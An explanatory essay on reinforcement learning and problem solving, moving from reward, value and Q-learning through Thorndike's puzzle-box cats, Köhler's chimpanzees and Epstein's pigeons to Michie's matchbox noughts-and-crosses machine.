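# Reinforcement learning by trial and error, and whether it amounts to problem solving

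## Learning from reward, and what counts as solving a problem

Reinforcement learning is learning which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. A learner (an animal, a person or a computer program) tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that are rewarded. Nobody shows it the correct action. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning in animals since the late nineteenth century, and computer scientists have since turned it into algorithms that train programs to play board games, control robots and answer questions in mathematics. The term has several meanings. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas separates the learning problem from the algorithms that address it and from the branch of computer science that studies both.

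Trial-and-error learning often produces behaviour that fits its circumstances very well, but that alone does not make the learner a problem solver. A learner that has worked out what to do may look the same from outside as one that has merely kept the habits that happened to be rewarded, at least while circumstances stay the same. Much of the dispute over animals and machines is about how to tell the two apart.

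### The loop of action and reward

Suppose a guest in a borrowed flat finds a coffee machine and a grinder with ten settings, but no manual. The guest starts in one situation (whole beans in a jar) and takes an action (grinding them), which leads to a new situation (ground beans) and no reward. Brewing the coffee leads to a full cup, also with no reward. The reward, good or bad, comes from drinking it, and the next morning the process starts over. Computer scientists call each situation a state, and they require it to include everything from the past that still matters. If the machine clogs after every tenth cup, the state must include the number of cups since the last cleaning.

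A policy is the rule by which the learner chooses an action in each situation. It can be as simple as a list, such as "if the beans are whole, grind them; if they are ground, brew them." It can also involve chance, as when the guest uses setting four most mornings and occasionally another.

Reward and value are different things, and Haas also uses coffee to separate them. Only drinking the coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans has value all the same, because it is a necessary step towards the drink. The value of a situation is the total future reward that the learner can expect from there, and the usual way of adding up that total gives later rewards less weight:

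$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $G_t$ is the cumulative discounted reward from time $t$ onwards, $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the next action, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1. Suppose a good cup gives a reward of 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. With the full cup, the total is 10. With ground beans, it is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and with whole beans, it is 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If $\gamma$ were 0, the total in both earlier situations would be 0, and the guest would have no reason to grind the beans.

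Value is the expected size of this total, so it depends on how likely each outcome is. If the machine jams one morning in five and yields no coffee, ground beans have a value of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. Value also depends on the policy. Ground beans have no value to someone who always grinds them and then leaves without making coffee. Learners seldom know these values in advance, so they estimate them from experience. Many methods do this using prediction errors, the differences between the reward a learner expected and what it now has reason to expect.

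To get good coffee, the guest should use whichever of the grinder's ten settings has worked best so far, which computer scientists call exploiting. But to find out whether another setting is better, the guest has to try others and put up with some bad cups, which they call exploring. A standard computer experiment tests learners on 2,000 randomly generated sets of ten options, with 1,000 choices in each set. Each option has its own average payoff, and individual payoffs vary a good deal around it. A learner that always took the option with the best record so far earned about 1 point per choice, when about 1.55 was possible. It found the best option in only about a third of the sets. In the rest, the first samples of that option were disappointing and the learner never went back to it. A learner that chose at random one time in ten did better in the long run, but it could never pick the best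 option more than 91 per cent of the time because it kept choosing at random even after it had found that option.

Trial and error would be unnecessary if the flat's owner telephoned each morning with the right setting. That would be supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the correct answer for each example and the learner adjusts until its own answers match. A reward, by contrast, depends on the action the learner took and doesn't show whether another action would have earned more. The reinforcement learner has to try other actions to find out. It also has to work out which of its actions affected the reward, since a bitter cup may be the fault of the grind, the water or the beans. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called this the credit-assignment problem in 1961.

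Machines and animals get their rewards from different sources. A researcher specifies what a machine should achieve by writing a rule that turns events into numbers. Animals have no such researcher. Haas cites Juechems and Summerfield, who call this the paradox of reward, because the taste of an apple is a sensation like any other and something inside the animal has to turn it into a reward. Computer scientists commonly describe maximising reward as the learner's goal in both cases. This technical usage does not settle whether the learner has a goal of its own, which is a question for theories of agency.

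### What makes something a problem

The classic definition of a problem comes from Karl Duncker, a psychologist of the Gestalt school, which held that thinking means grasping how a whole situation fits together. Duncker wrote in 1945 that a problem arises when a living creature "has a goal but does not know how" to reach it. *Problem Solving As a Sufficient Condition of the Creative Process* quotes this definition and contrasts problems with tasks, in which someone wants a result and already knows the steps towards it. Most adults know how to subtract, so 239 − 14 is a task for them even if they have never done that particular sum, but it is a problem, and probably an unsolvable one, for a preschooler.

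The same question can be a problem for one solver and not for another. Öllinger and Goel (2010), in *Problem Solving*, give the example of 3 × 4. An adult recalls the answer. A seven-year-old who is learning to multiply has to apply rules to find it, and a two-year-old does not understand the question well enough to have a problem.

Learning by repetition turns a problem into a task. Someone facing a new coffee machine has a problem on the first morning, but by the hundredth they work it smoothly and no longer have a problem to solve. Skill at the end of training is therefore poor evidence of problem solving at that moment, even if the learner solved problems earlier.

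Duncker's definition also assumes a lot. It refers to a living creature, which would exclude machines by wording alone, and to having a goal and not knowing something, which are the points in dispute. Some researchers would require more. *Is There a Problem in the Laboratory?* questions whether goal-directedness is enough, and notes that people also talk about the pressure they feel from a problem and the trouble it causes. If felt trouble were part of the definition, behaviour could hardly show whether a rat or a program has a problem, whereas Duncker's definition at least has consequences that an experimenter can look for.

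The best-known of Duncker's own examples shows what he thought solving a problem involved. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour, and rays strong enough to destroy it will also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. Duncker asked people to think aloud as they looked for a treatment, and he charted their proposals. Some tried to keep the rays away from healthy tissue, some to make the tissue less sensitive, and some to weaken the rays along their path. Only the last idea led to the answer, which is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. People tried out their ideas in thought, and nobody could have learned the answer by treating patients at random and keeping what worked.

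Simon and Newell made this picture precise enough to program. Their article *Human Problem Solving* describes the theory as it stood in 1970. In this theory, a person represents a problem as a space of possible states of knowledge, each consisting of what the solver knows at a given moment. Operators lead from one state to another. Solving the problem means finding a path to a state that contains the answer, and at every step the solver must choose which state to continue from and which operator to apply.

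Simon and Newell's standard example is a sum in letters, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. That leaves nine letters and nine digits, or 362,880 possible assignments. Someone who tested five a minute would need more than a month, yet many people finish in ten minutes or less. They begin with the most constrained column. Since 5 + 5 = 10, T must be 0, with 1 to carry, and each digit found this way narrows the possibilities in the other columns. Eventually only three letters and three digits remain, which can be matched in six ways. Rules of thumb that cut a search down like this are called heuristics. One of the most general is means-ends analysis, in which the solver compares the present state with the goal and looks for an operator that reduces the difference.

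People need such help even when there are few possibilities to search. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves discs one at a time between three pegs and may never place a larger disc on a smaller one. Five discs have only 243 possible arrangements, yet most people find the puzzle very difficult. Simon and Newell concluded that human solvers can manage, or will tolerate, very little trial and error.

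Their theory assumes the solver already has a space to search, and it does not explain where that space comes from. A good choice of space can make search unnecessary. To find how many matches a knockout tennis tournament with 109 players needs, one could examine possible draws, or notice that each match eliminates one player and all but one must be eliminated, so the answer is 108. Ohlsson (2012) judged that heuristic search was still both central to the theory of problem solving and seriously incomplete, and took the origin of problem spaces and search strategies as the question to pursue.

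The gap matters for machines because the designer of a reinforcement learning program usually decides what counts as a state and what counts as an action. Simon and Newell had already rejected a version of the argument that this makes the designer the real problem solver. Their evidence was that people who have solved one chess problem have a suitable problem space for the next, but don't find it trivial.

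### Two things that might be solving it

Reinforcement learning is easy to describe in terms of spaces and paths, but the fit is looser than it looks. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) states that finding the policy with the most cumulative reward can be formulated as a search for the best path from an initial state to a goal state. Some reward tasks, however, have no goal state; a controller that balances a pole earns reward for as long as the pole stays up. More importantly, Simon and Newell distinguish the task environment, which is an all-knowing observer's description of the problem, from the problem space, which is the solver's own representation of it. A rat that blunders through a maze follows a path through the observer's space, but this doesn't show that the rat has a space of its own and is searching it.

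*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes another kind of search. On a common view, the learner searches through possible policies, or rules of behaviour, until it finds one good enough to count as a solution. The paper likens this to Newell's problem space. Each step of this search changes the whole policy, and a trip through the maze only tests the current one.

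The problem solver could then be either the training process, which changes the policy through reward, or the trained system, which acts. If training produces a fixed list of which action to take in each situation, the search took place during training and the trained system only looks up its actions. If training produces a system that itself tries out possibilities before it acts, the trained system searches too. The two are easy to tell apart when engineers freeze a program after training, but in an animal they share one body and learning never quite stops. Abel and colleagues would like the field to study more artificial systems that keep learning in this way, and to treat learning as adaptation without an end point.

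Four questions help to say what a given learner is doing. The answers may differ for the process and for its product.

1. Does behaviour change because of its delayed consequences? The guest comes to grind beans although grinding pays nothing at the time. What matters is that the later reward caused the change. A reflex that happened to be useful would not qualify.

2. Does behaviour adjust at once when the outcome or the route changes? Suppose a bout of illness has put the guest off coffee, or a packet of ready-ground coffee turns up in the cupboard. Someone who knows what grinding is for stops that same morning. A learner that has only stored values (model-free, in the technical term) keeps grinding until new experience corrects them, while a model-based learner can work out the consequences afresh.

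3. Does the system compare possible actions before acting? Picking the largest of several stored numbers is a comparison of a thin sort. The question concerns predicted consequences, and behaviour by itself often cannot answer it, since a practised habit and a quick piece of reasoning can end in the same movement.

4. Can it solve problems unlike those it was rewarded on? Duncker's definition makes this one hard to avoid, because a learner that repeats a known solution has only a task. Unlikeness comes in degrees: another brand of grinder is a small step from the first, and a camping stove with a saucepan is a larger one.

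Learning from reward and searching ahead for a solution can occur separately. A simple program for noughts and crosses can store a value for every position on the board and usually move to whichever next position has the highest value. With enough games against a short-sighted opponent, it learns to set traps several moves deep, although it never looks further ahead than its own next move. The Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon built with J. C. Shaw in the 1950s, was not trained with rewards. It proved theorems in symbolic logic by searching through possible steps, about fifty branches for a harder proof according to Simon and Newell.

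## Cats in puzzle boxes, apes with sticks and pigeons with boxes

In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), the American psychologist Edward Thorndike complained that most beliefs about clever animals came from anecdotes. He wrote that dogs get lost all the time and nobody reports it, but people talk about the one that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers. People who told such stories seldom knew what the animal had done before. A cat that opens a door may have understood the latch, or it may have struck the latch by accident weeks earlier and kept the habit. Thorndike decided to watch such habits form from the first day. He published the experiments in 1898, and the 1911 book reprints them.

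### Thorndike's boxes

Thorndike shut hungry young cats, one at a time, in wooden boxes about 20 inches long and 12 high, and left food outside where they could see it. In box A the cat had to pull a wire loop that hung near the front. In box C it had to turn a wooden button, and in box G it had to press a thumb latch and push the door. Box K opened only after three separate acts. Box Z had nothing to operate, and Thorndike let the cat out when it licked itself.

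Most of the cats behaved alike at first. They squeezed at the gaps, bit the bars and clawed at whatever they could reach, for eight or ten minutes on end, and paid little attention to the food. Sooner or later a paw caught the loop or the button and the door opened. The cat ate, and Thorndike put it back for another trial. Cat 12, a kitten of four to six months, had 24 trials in box A:

| Trials | Seconds to escape | Average |
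|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 160, 30, 90, 60, 15, 28 | 64 |
| 7–12 | 20, 30, 22, 11, 15, 20 | 20 |
| 13–18 | 12, 10, 14, 10, 8, 8 | 10 |
| 19–24 | 5, 10, 8, 6, 6, 7 | 7 |

The averages fall steadily, but individual times fluctuate, especially early on. Thorndike attributed the early fluctuations to luck, since the first few successes might all be accidents.

Thorndike's main argument against reasoning was that the cats' escape times fell gradually. A cat that understood how the box worked would do the right thing at once and keep doing it, so its times should drop suddenly and stay low. He found no such drop in scores of records. He thought the slow decline represented "the wearing smooth of a path in the brain", as success strengthened one movement and the useless ones died away. He allowed that one success might be enough to fix a simple, obvious movement, so a sudden drop in those cases would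 not prove reasoning. Some cats came close to learning this quickly with a lever, and with a string that they could hook in from outside the bars.

Thorndike had other evidence too. Of the eight cats he put in the box with the thumb latch, five got out, but only three learned to open it. The other two escaped slowly several times and then stopped trying, which would be odd if they had worked out what the latch did. Cats that had watched another cat pull a string to get out and reach its fish later struggled just as if they had not seen it.

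Thorndike generalized these results into the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those that bring satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and so more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort has a greater effect. He defined a satisfying state by the animal's behavior, as one that it does nothing to avoid and often acts to bring about. He also expected a cat to learn quickly if the door opened one second after it turned the button, but almost certainly never to learn if the delay was five hundred seconds. He thought the law of effect and a second law, that repetition strengthens a connection, accounted for all learning, including human reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later argued that psychology cannot do without some version of the law of effect.

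In this theory, the food only strengthens the connection. The psychologist Eliot Hearst explains that the animal comes to feel like making a certain movement in a certain place, but does not come to expect anything. A cat that no longer liked fish should therefore keep clawing at the loop, at least for a while. Experimenters later tested this kind of prediction on rats by spoiling their food.

### A terrier at the gate

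In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, the British zoologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan describes how his fox terrier, Tony, learned to let himself out into the road. Tony would lift the latch of the gate with his head and wait for the gate to swing open. Morgan had seen him discover this by chance, though a stranger would have thought the dog knew what he was doing. At first, Tony ran along the low wall beside the gate and pushed his head between the railings in one place after another, apparently just to look at the road. One day he happened to do this under the latch and lifted it. He was already looking out somewhere else when he noticed the gate moving, and he bolted out. From then on, Morgan waited for Tony to lift the latch himself. It took about a dozen outings, over nearly three weeks, before Tony went straight to the right gap.

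Morgan judged the case by what psychologists call Morgan's canon, the rule that an animal's behaviour should not be explained by a higher mental process if a lower one can fairly account for it. Tony could have learned the trick without any idea of how lifting the latch led to the road, so Morgan did not credit him with one. In *Morgan's canon, Garner's phonograph, and the evolutionary origins of language and reason* (2000), the historian Gregory Radick dates the canon to 1892.

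Morgan based his canon on evolution, not on a preference for simple explanations. If higher faculties grew out of lower ones, he argued, some animals must have the lower without the higher, so we need good reason to assume that an animal has the higher ones. He conceded that reasoning would often be the simpler explanation, but replied that simplicity is no test of truth. He added that where there is independent evidence that an animal has a higher faculty, the canon allows us to explain a particular act by that faculty.

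Morgan also tested Tony's skill under changed conditions. He threw a ball so that it bounced off to the left, and within four days the dog was cutting across to meet it. On the fifth day he threw it so that it bounced to the right, but Tony raced off to the left and searched for eleven minutes.

Still, Morgan credited animals with more than Thorndike did. He discusses another writer's story of a dog that chased a rabbit nearly every morning along a curved shrubbery and always lost it down a drain. One day the dog ran straight to the drain and caught the rabbit there. The writer thought the dog had grasped that a chord is shorter than its arc. Morgan thought the sight of the rabbit had reminded the dog of the drain. L. T. Hobhouse, another student of animal minds, objected that a dog wants the rabbit, not the drain, so it must have expected the rabbit to turn up there. Morgan answered that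 this was what he had meant. An animal can therefore act on an expectation, which is at least one possibility between understanding geometry and following a blind habit.

### Sultan and the bananas

The Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler (1925), in *The Mentality of Apes*, thought that Thorndike had set his cats an unfair test. From inside a box, a cat could often see a lever or the end of a rope but not how it was connected to the door, so even an intelligent animal could do little except try things. Köhler also pointed to a result that Thorndike had reported but could not explain. Cats that were released for licking themselves eventually did little more than turn their heads, and if the door stayed shut they did not immediately lick again, whereas cats that pressed a thumb latch without success did press again. If food merely stamps in movements, it is hard to see why the cats treated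 the two actions so differently.

Köhler studied chimpanzees for several years at a research station on Tenerife, and he made nearly all the observations in his book in the first half of 1914. In his tests the direct way to a piece of fruit was blocked, but a roundabout way was open and the animal could see everything it needed. Even a dog could sometimes solve this kind of problem. Köhler put her in a blind alley closed off by a fence and placed food on the far side, and she turned at once and ran out and round to it in a smooth curve. When he dropped the food just beyond the fence, she stood pushing at the fence instead of going round.

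Köhler's best-known subject was a young male chimpanzee called Sultan. In January 1914 Köhler put Sultan and five other chimpanzees in a room with a banana fixed to the ceiling, out of reach, and a wooden box on the floor about two and a half metres away. All six jumped for the fruit. Sultan soon gave up and paced about. Then he stopped in front of the box, tipped it hastily towards the banana, climbed on it while it was still half a metre short, and jumped. About five minutes had passed since the start, but only a few seconds since he stopped at the box.

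In the two-stick experiment, Köhler gave Sultan two hollow bamboo rods, each too short to reach some fruit outside the bars. For more than an hour Sultan failed to get it. He dragged a box to the bars, where it was useless, and later used one rod to push the other along the ground until it touched the fruit. Köhler put a finger into the open end of a rod as a hint, but this had no effect, so he ended the test and left the keeper to watch. The keeper reported that within five minutes Sultan, while playing idly with the rods, found that he was holding them end to end, pushed the thinner one into the thicker, and ran to the bars to pull in a banana.

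Köhler accepted that the joining was an accident and cared more about what followed. Sultan put the rods back together whenever they came apart, and took them apart when the long tool got in his way. Later he added a third rod. At one demonstration, he was about to join two rods when he stopped, looked at the other end of the wide one and dropped both. Köhler found that the wide rod was closed at both ends. When Köhler plugged a rod's opening with wood, Sultan pulled the plug out.

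Köhler called such behaviour insight, and his criterion for it was "a complete solution with reference to the whole lay-out of the field". The animal takes in how the parts of the situation are related, then acts in a way that fits them from the start and continues without a break. An observer can tell this from a lucky success, which consists of separate movements that start and stop and only happen to add up to a solution. Köhler also considered the pauses very important. A visiting colleague who was sceptical about ape intelligence saw Sultan fail three times and then sit still, scratching his head and looking slowly over the scene. Nothing else impressed the colleague as much.

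Köhler reported the apes' failures in as much detail as their successes. A younger male, Koko, dragged a box under some fruit after about a quarter of an hour. Minutes later, when the fruit had been moved, he brought the box most of the way and then seemed lost. He didn't manage it again for nineteen days, during which he sometimes attacked the box in a rage. When apes had to stack boxes, they quickly saw that the second one should go higher up, but they fumbled with it until it stayed there by luck. Köhler called Sultan's useless trip to the bars with a box a crude stupidity, the after-effect of a real solution that repetition had turned into a habit. Evidently the same animal can learn in both ways, and repeating a successful solution can make it act less intelligently.

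Köhler also knew little about his animals' earlier lives. The University of Auckland's *Life stories of famous problem-solving chimps revealed* (2026), on research by the psychologist Javier Virués-Ortega, reports that they had lived in the wild until they were captured as juveniles. Most were between four and seven years old when Köhler tested them. They'd had years to learn what branches and other objects are good for, and nobody had kept a record, the same gap that Thorndike found in the stories about pets.

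### Pigeons with the same problem

Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, closed the gap by giving Köhler's box problem to pigeons they had trained in the relevant skills themselves. Pigeons do not normally push boxes or climb on them to reach things. The researchers rewarded each bird for pushing a small cardboard box towards a green spot, which they moved to new places along the wall, and gave no reward for pushing when the spot was absent. In other sessions they fixed the box in place under a toy banana and rewarded the bird for climbing up and pecking the banana. They also left each bird alone with the banana out of reach until the bird stopped jumping and flying at it. They never rewarded a bird for pushing the box while the banana was present.

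In the test, the banana hung 41 centimetres above the floor, the box was somewhere else and there was no green spot. The first three birds behaved much alike. Each stretched towards the banana, turned around and looked back and forth between the banana and the box. Then, rather suddenly, it began to push the box towards the banana, correcting its course on the way. It stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked the banana. A fourth bird took 24 minutes, mostly under strong lights for filming, but finished less than four minutes after the experimenters turned the lights down.

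Seven other birds had different training. Two had learned to peck the banana but not to climb. They stretched for it and gave up after a few minutes. Two had learned to climb and peck but never to push, and they left the box where it was. Another two had learned to push the box, but not towards anything. They pushed it over much of the floor and hardly looked up. After more than 14 minutes, one of them stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. The last bird had both skills, but the experimenters had not trained it to stop jumping. Like the chimpanzees, it leapt at the banana for several minutes before it turned to the box, and it solved the problem after about seven minutes.

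Epstein and colleagues offer a moment-by-moment explanation of how the successful birds behaved. The banana and the box each prompted a habit, and the bird looked puzzled while these competed. Jumping at the banana had long since stopped bringing a reward, so it soon faded. The bird then turned more to the box, and a box straight ahead was a cue for pushing. Pushing brought the box under the banana, and the bird had already learned to climb and peck when it saw that arrangement. They call this automatic chaining, because one habit produces the cue for the next. On this account, the bird never has to foresee what pushing will lead to.

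The account is least complete on why the birds pushed the box towards the banana, which Epstein and colleagues called unclear. They found that birds that had learned to push the box to the spot, but had never learned to peck the banana, did not steer towards the banana in the test. Once the experimenters had taught them to peck it, they steered towards it. Apparently a history of reward had made the banana a target, and the birds treated it as they had treated the spot.

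*Pigeons, portals, and Pacman* (Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later replication in which a researcher named Luciano trained two pigeons to push the box away from the green spot. When faced with the banana, one pushed the box away from it and the other did not push at all. A bird that saw the box as something to stand on should have brought it closer, whatever it had learned about spots. Only two pigeons were tested, but the result is what the explanation by transferred habits predicts.

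Epstein's pigeons did more than repeat what they had learned. They had never before moved a box under a banana, yet all four did it the first time they needed to. Pigeons also seem able to combine more than two skills. Epstein (1985), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires*, taught climbing, pushing and pecking separately, and Epstein (1987), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, added opening a door. When he put the box behind the door, the pigeon quickly combined all four skills. So an animal can solve a new problem by combining skills it learned from reward. But the experimenter made the problem much easier by choosing skills to fit a solution he already knew, whereas a wild chimpanzee learns thousands of things that have nothing to do with boxes.

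### Slow curves and sudden solutions

Gradual learning is weaker evidence than Thorndike thought that his cats didn't understand what they were doing. Escape times depend on more than whether a cat knows what to do. Thorndike himself noted that a cat spends some of the time collecting itself after being dropped in the box, and some getting the movement right. People who understand a stiff lock still open it faster on the twentieth attempt than on the first. And when an animal can't see the mechanism, even a clever one has to begin with accidents, so we would expect slow progress either way. His point about the two cats that escaped and then failed is weak for a similar reason. Koko lost his solution too, yet few readers of Köhler's account would say that he had understood nothing. The curves show that gradual strengthening is enough to explain how the cats learned, but they don't rule out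 that some cats had an inkling of what the loop did.

A sudden solution is not good evidence of insight either. Epstein's pigeons met Köhler's standard because their solutions were sudden, direct and continuous, and people who watched the tapes freely credited them with human thoughts and feelings. Yet those solutions followed a known history of rewards. Even the pigeon that pushed its box about for 14 minutes would have seemed to solve the problem suddenly to someone who saw only the last few seconds, when it stopped the box under a banana, climbed up and pecked.

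None of this proves that Sultan was doing what the pigeons did. Morgan's canon favours the lower explanation unless there is independent evidence for the higher one, and some of Köhler's observations look like such evidence. Sultan's inspection of the closed rod is much harder to explain as a combination of old habits than his dash with the box. It suggests that he was considering whether the rods would fit before he tried them, but it doesn't establish this, because his earlier history is unknown and he had spent many hours poking straws into holes.

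Newer experiments cover more species and tasks, but the difficulty remains. In one popular task, an animal has to bend a straight piece of material into a hook to get food. The 2024 review *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* notes that primates and large-brained birds rarely fail again after their first success, and that researchers have taken this as a sign of sudden insight. Thorndike would have asked whether bending is the kind of definite act that an animal can learn from a single success. Quick mastery after the first success also doesn't explain how the animal came to bend the material the first time.

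The philosopher Eli Shupe, in *The irreconcilability of insight* (2024), thinks that part of the trouble is the word "insight". Psychologists who study people usually identify insight by asking them, and many treat the "aha" feeling as part of it. Animals cannot report such a feeling, so those who study them look for solutions that learned associations cannot explain, and describe these in terms borrowed from the human research. Shupe argues that these are two different things, and that even conclusive evidence of insight in animals would reveal little about human insight. She wants researchers to ask whether animals reason from means to ends. That seems the better question, because it concerns what the animal knows about its actions and makes the speed of the solution less important.

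Rodrigues and colleagues tried to make such performances easier to measure with a touchscreen game, in which a pigeon pecks at small markers to steer an icon towards a target and earns grain when the icon arrives. The birds learned to steer around barriers towards a picture of a banana and, in separate training, to use portals that carried the icon across the screen towards a green dot. The tests combined the two skills in puzzles the birds had not seen. Eight pigeons started, and only three reached the tests. Some of these applied what they had learned to the new puzzles. The researchers count this as insight, but they use the word in Epstein's sense, for separately rewarded skills that combine in a new situation.

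## A table of values that learns a route

### Matchboxes and beads

In the early 1960s Donald Michie, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh, built a matchbox machine that learned to play noughts and crosses. He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. Michie could see what a success had changed in the machine by opening a box and counting the beads, whereas Thorndike could only guess what it had changed inside a cat.

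The machine always made the opening move. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, counted 287 different positions that it could face on its turn, treating rotations and mirror images as one position. Each position had its own box, with a drawing on the front and beads of several colours inside, one colour for each square where the machine could play. To get a move, the operator found the box for the current position, shook it and tilted it forward so that the beads ran down to a V-shaped partition. The colour of the first bead to arrive showed which square to play.

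At the end of the game, Michie went back to the three or four boxes the machine had used. If the machine had lost, he took away the bead it had drawn from each. After a draw he put each bead back and added another of the same colour, and after a win he added three.

The opening box contained four beads for each of three moves (a corner, a side or the centre), so each move had a one-in-three chance. If the machine opened in a corner and won, seven of the 15 beads were then for a corner, and the chance of that opening rose to 47 per cent. If it lost, the chance fell to 27 per cent. Boxes for later moves held fewer beads, and those for the machine's fourth move had only one of each colour, so a single loss could remove a move for good. Michie's rough answer to the credit-assignment problem was to make late moves change fastest, because they are more likely to be responsible for the result.

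Martin Gardner (1962) reports in *How to build a game-learning machine* that Michie played 220 games against MENACE over two days. He beat it easily at first, but it soon stopped using every opening except the corner, and after the twentieth game it was drawing consistently. Michie then tried unsound moves to trap it. These worked until the machine learned to deal with them, and he gave up after losing eight games out of ten. Noughts and crosses is a draw if both sides play well, so MENACE could win only because Michie was taking risks, but it had learned to play without anyone showing it a good move.

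But Michie had done much of the work himself. He had listed the positions, merged the mirror images and left out illegal moves, and a person had to match the board to the right box. The machine did not calculate how its opponent might reply. When it drew a bead, the only trace of its earlier games was the number of beads of each colour.

Gardner designed a smaller machine for hexapawn, a game with three pawns a side on a board of nine squares. It needed only 24 boxes. He also changed the rule for losses so that the machine lost only the bead for its last move. An empty box marked a position from which every move loses, so if the machine later reached one, it resigned and lost the bead for its previous move, which had led there. In Gardner's example, the machine played perfectly after 36 games, 11 of which it had lost.

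### Passing value back along the route

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, passes back numbers instead. The learner keeps a table with one entry for each action in each state. The entry, written $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions afterwards. After every action, the learner corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

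The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old entry. The reward just received is $r$, and $s'$ is the state the learner is now in. The term $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the largest entry for any action $a'$ available in $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. The sum $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is a new estimate of what the action was worth. Subtracting the old estimate gives the prediction error, in square brackets. The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the learner corrects in one update. If the action ended the run, there is no next state and the max term is 0.

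This rule is unusual because the learner uses one estimate to correct another, without waiting for the final result. Haas explains the idea with weather forecasts. Suppose Monday's forecast gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60 per cent. Tuesday's forecast uses later information, so one can already lower Monday's towards 60 per cent instead of waiting until Saturday to find out how wrong it was.

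In a two-step example, the learner starts at S, where it can stop or go on. "Stop" gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. "Go on" gives no reward and leads to M, where "go on" gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. In this example, $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and every entry starts at 0. The table below shows three runs through M.

| Run | Prediction error at S | Q(S, go on) | Prediction error at M | Q(M, go on) |
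|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

On the first run, going on from S gives no reward and leads to M, whose entry is still 0, so the entry for S doesn't change. Going on from M then gives a reward of 10, an error of 10, and adding half of that error raises M's entry to 5. On the second run, going on from S again gives no reward, but M's entry is now 5. The prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and adding half of it raises Q(S, go on) to 2.25. The value of "stop" can never exceed 1, so by the end of the second run going on has the higher value. With more runs, the two entries for going on approach their true values, 9 at S and 10 at M.

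The learner has to reach M before any of this can happen. If it had tried "stop" on its first run, Q(S, stop) would have risen to 0.5 while "go on" stayed at 0. A learner that always chose the action with the larger entry would then have stopped every time. Something else, such as an occasional random choice, has to take it through M twice before "go on" has the larger entry.

Haas recounts that in the mid-1990s, researchers found that prediction errors of this kind closely describe the firing of neurons that release dopamine. In experiments on monkeys, these neurons fired at first when juice arrived unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the earliest signal that juice was coming and hardly reacted to the juice itself. If the juice did not come, their firing dropped when it was due. The table shows the start of a similar shift, with the error shrinking at M and appearing at S. The match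 isn't perfect, because the simplest version of the theory predicts that when a reward comes early, firing will drop at the usual time, and experimenters did not find this drop. The results suggest that brains use something like prediction errors, but they don't show that animals have only stored values to rely on.

### When the goal is empty

Now suppose an experimenter removes the reward from the end of the route and puts the learner at M four times. Each time it goes on and receives nothing, and its entry for M halves, from 8.75 to 4.375, 2.19, 1.09 and about 0.55. The experimenter then puts it back at S. Q(S, go on) is still 4.5, because the learner corrects an entry only when it takes that action in that state. It therefore goes on to M instead of taking the guaranteed reward of 1, even though it received nothing the last four times it went on from M.

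A learner that also stores the fact that "go on" leads from S to M can do better. It calculates the value of going on from its current value for M, as 0 + 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.49. This is less than 1, so it stops on its first choice. Q-learning is model-free because its table records how good an action is but not where the action leads. The second learner is model-based, at least for this one step. The tests on rats with spoiled food rely on the same contrast.

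The model-free learner does eventually adjust. If it already has the correct value of 1 for "stop", three more fruitless trips from S lower Q(S, go on) to 2.50, 1.37 and 0.75, and then it stops. Anyone who watched only those later runs would see an animal or a program that had sensibly given up on an empty goal, so the first choice after the change is the informative one.

Even that choice doesn't separate the two kinds of learner cleanly. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, point out that a learner which remembers its experiences can use them more than once. Suppose ours has noted that going on from S gave no reward and led to M. After the visits to the empty goal, it applies the update rule to this note three times without moving. Q(S, go on) falls to 2.50, then 1.49, then 0.99, which is just under the value of stopping, so the learner stops at once when it returns to S. It has used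 only the Q-learning rule, but the note records where an action leads, which the plain table does not. Watkins and Dayan describe a continuum between the two methods. If the learner goes over its old experiences without end, it arrives at the same values as a learner that treats those experiences as a model and calculates the best actions from it.

There are good reasons to do without a model. Looking up a stored value takes one step, whereas working out consequences can take a great many. With ten possible actions at each point, there are a million possible sequences of six actions. Stored values make this calculation unnecessary as long as the world stays the same. A model can also be wrong, and a learner that plans with it will then choose badly.

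### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Q-learning needs neither a map of the learner's surroundings nor a teacher. Watkins and Dayan proved that, with probability 1, every entry in the table approaches its true value for the best possible policy. A learner with those values can act optimally by choosing the action with the largest value in each state.

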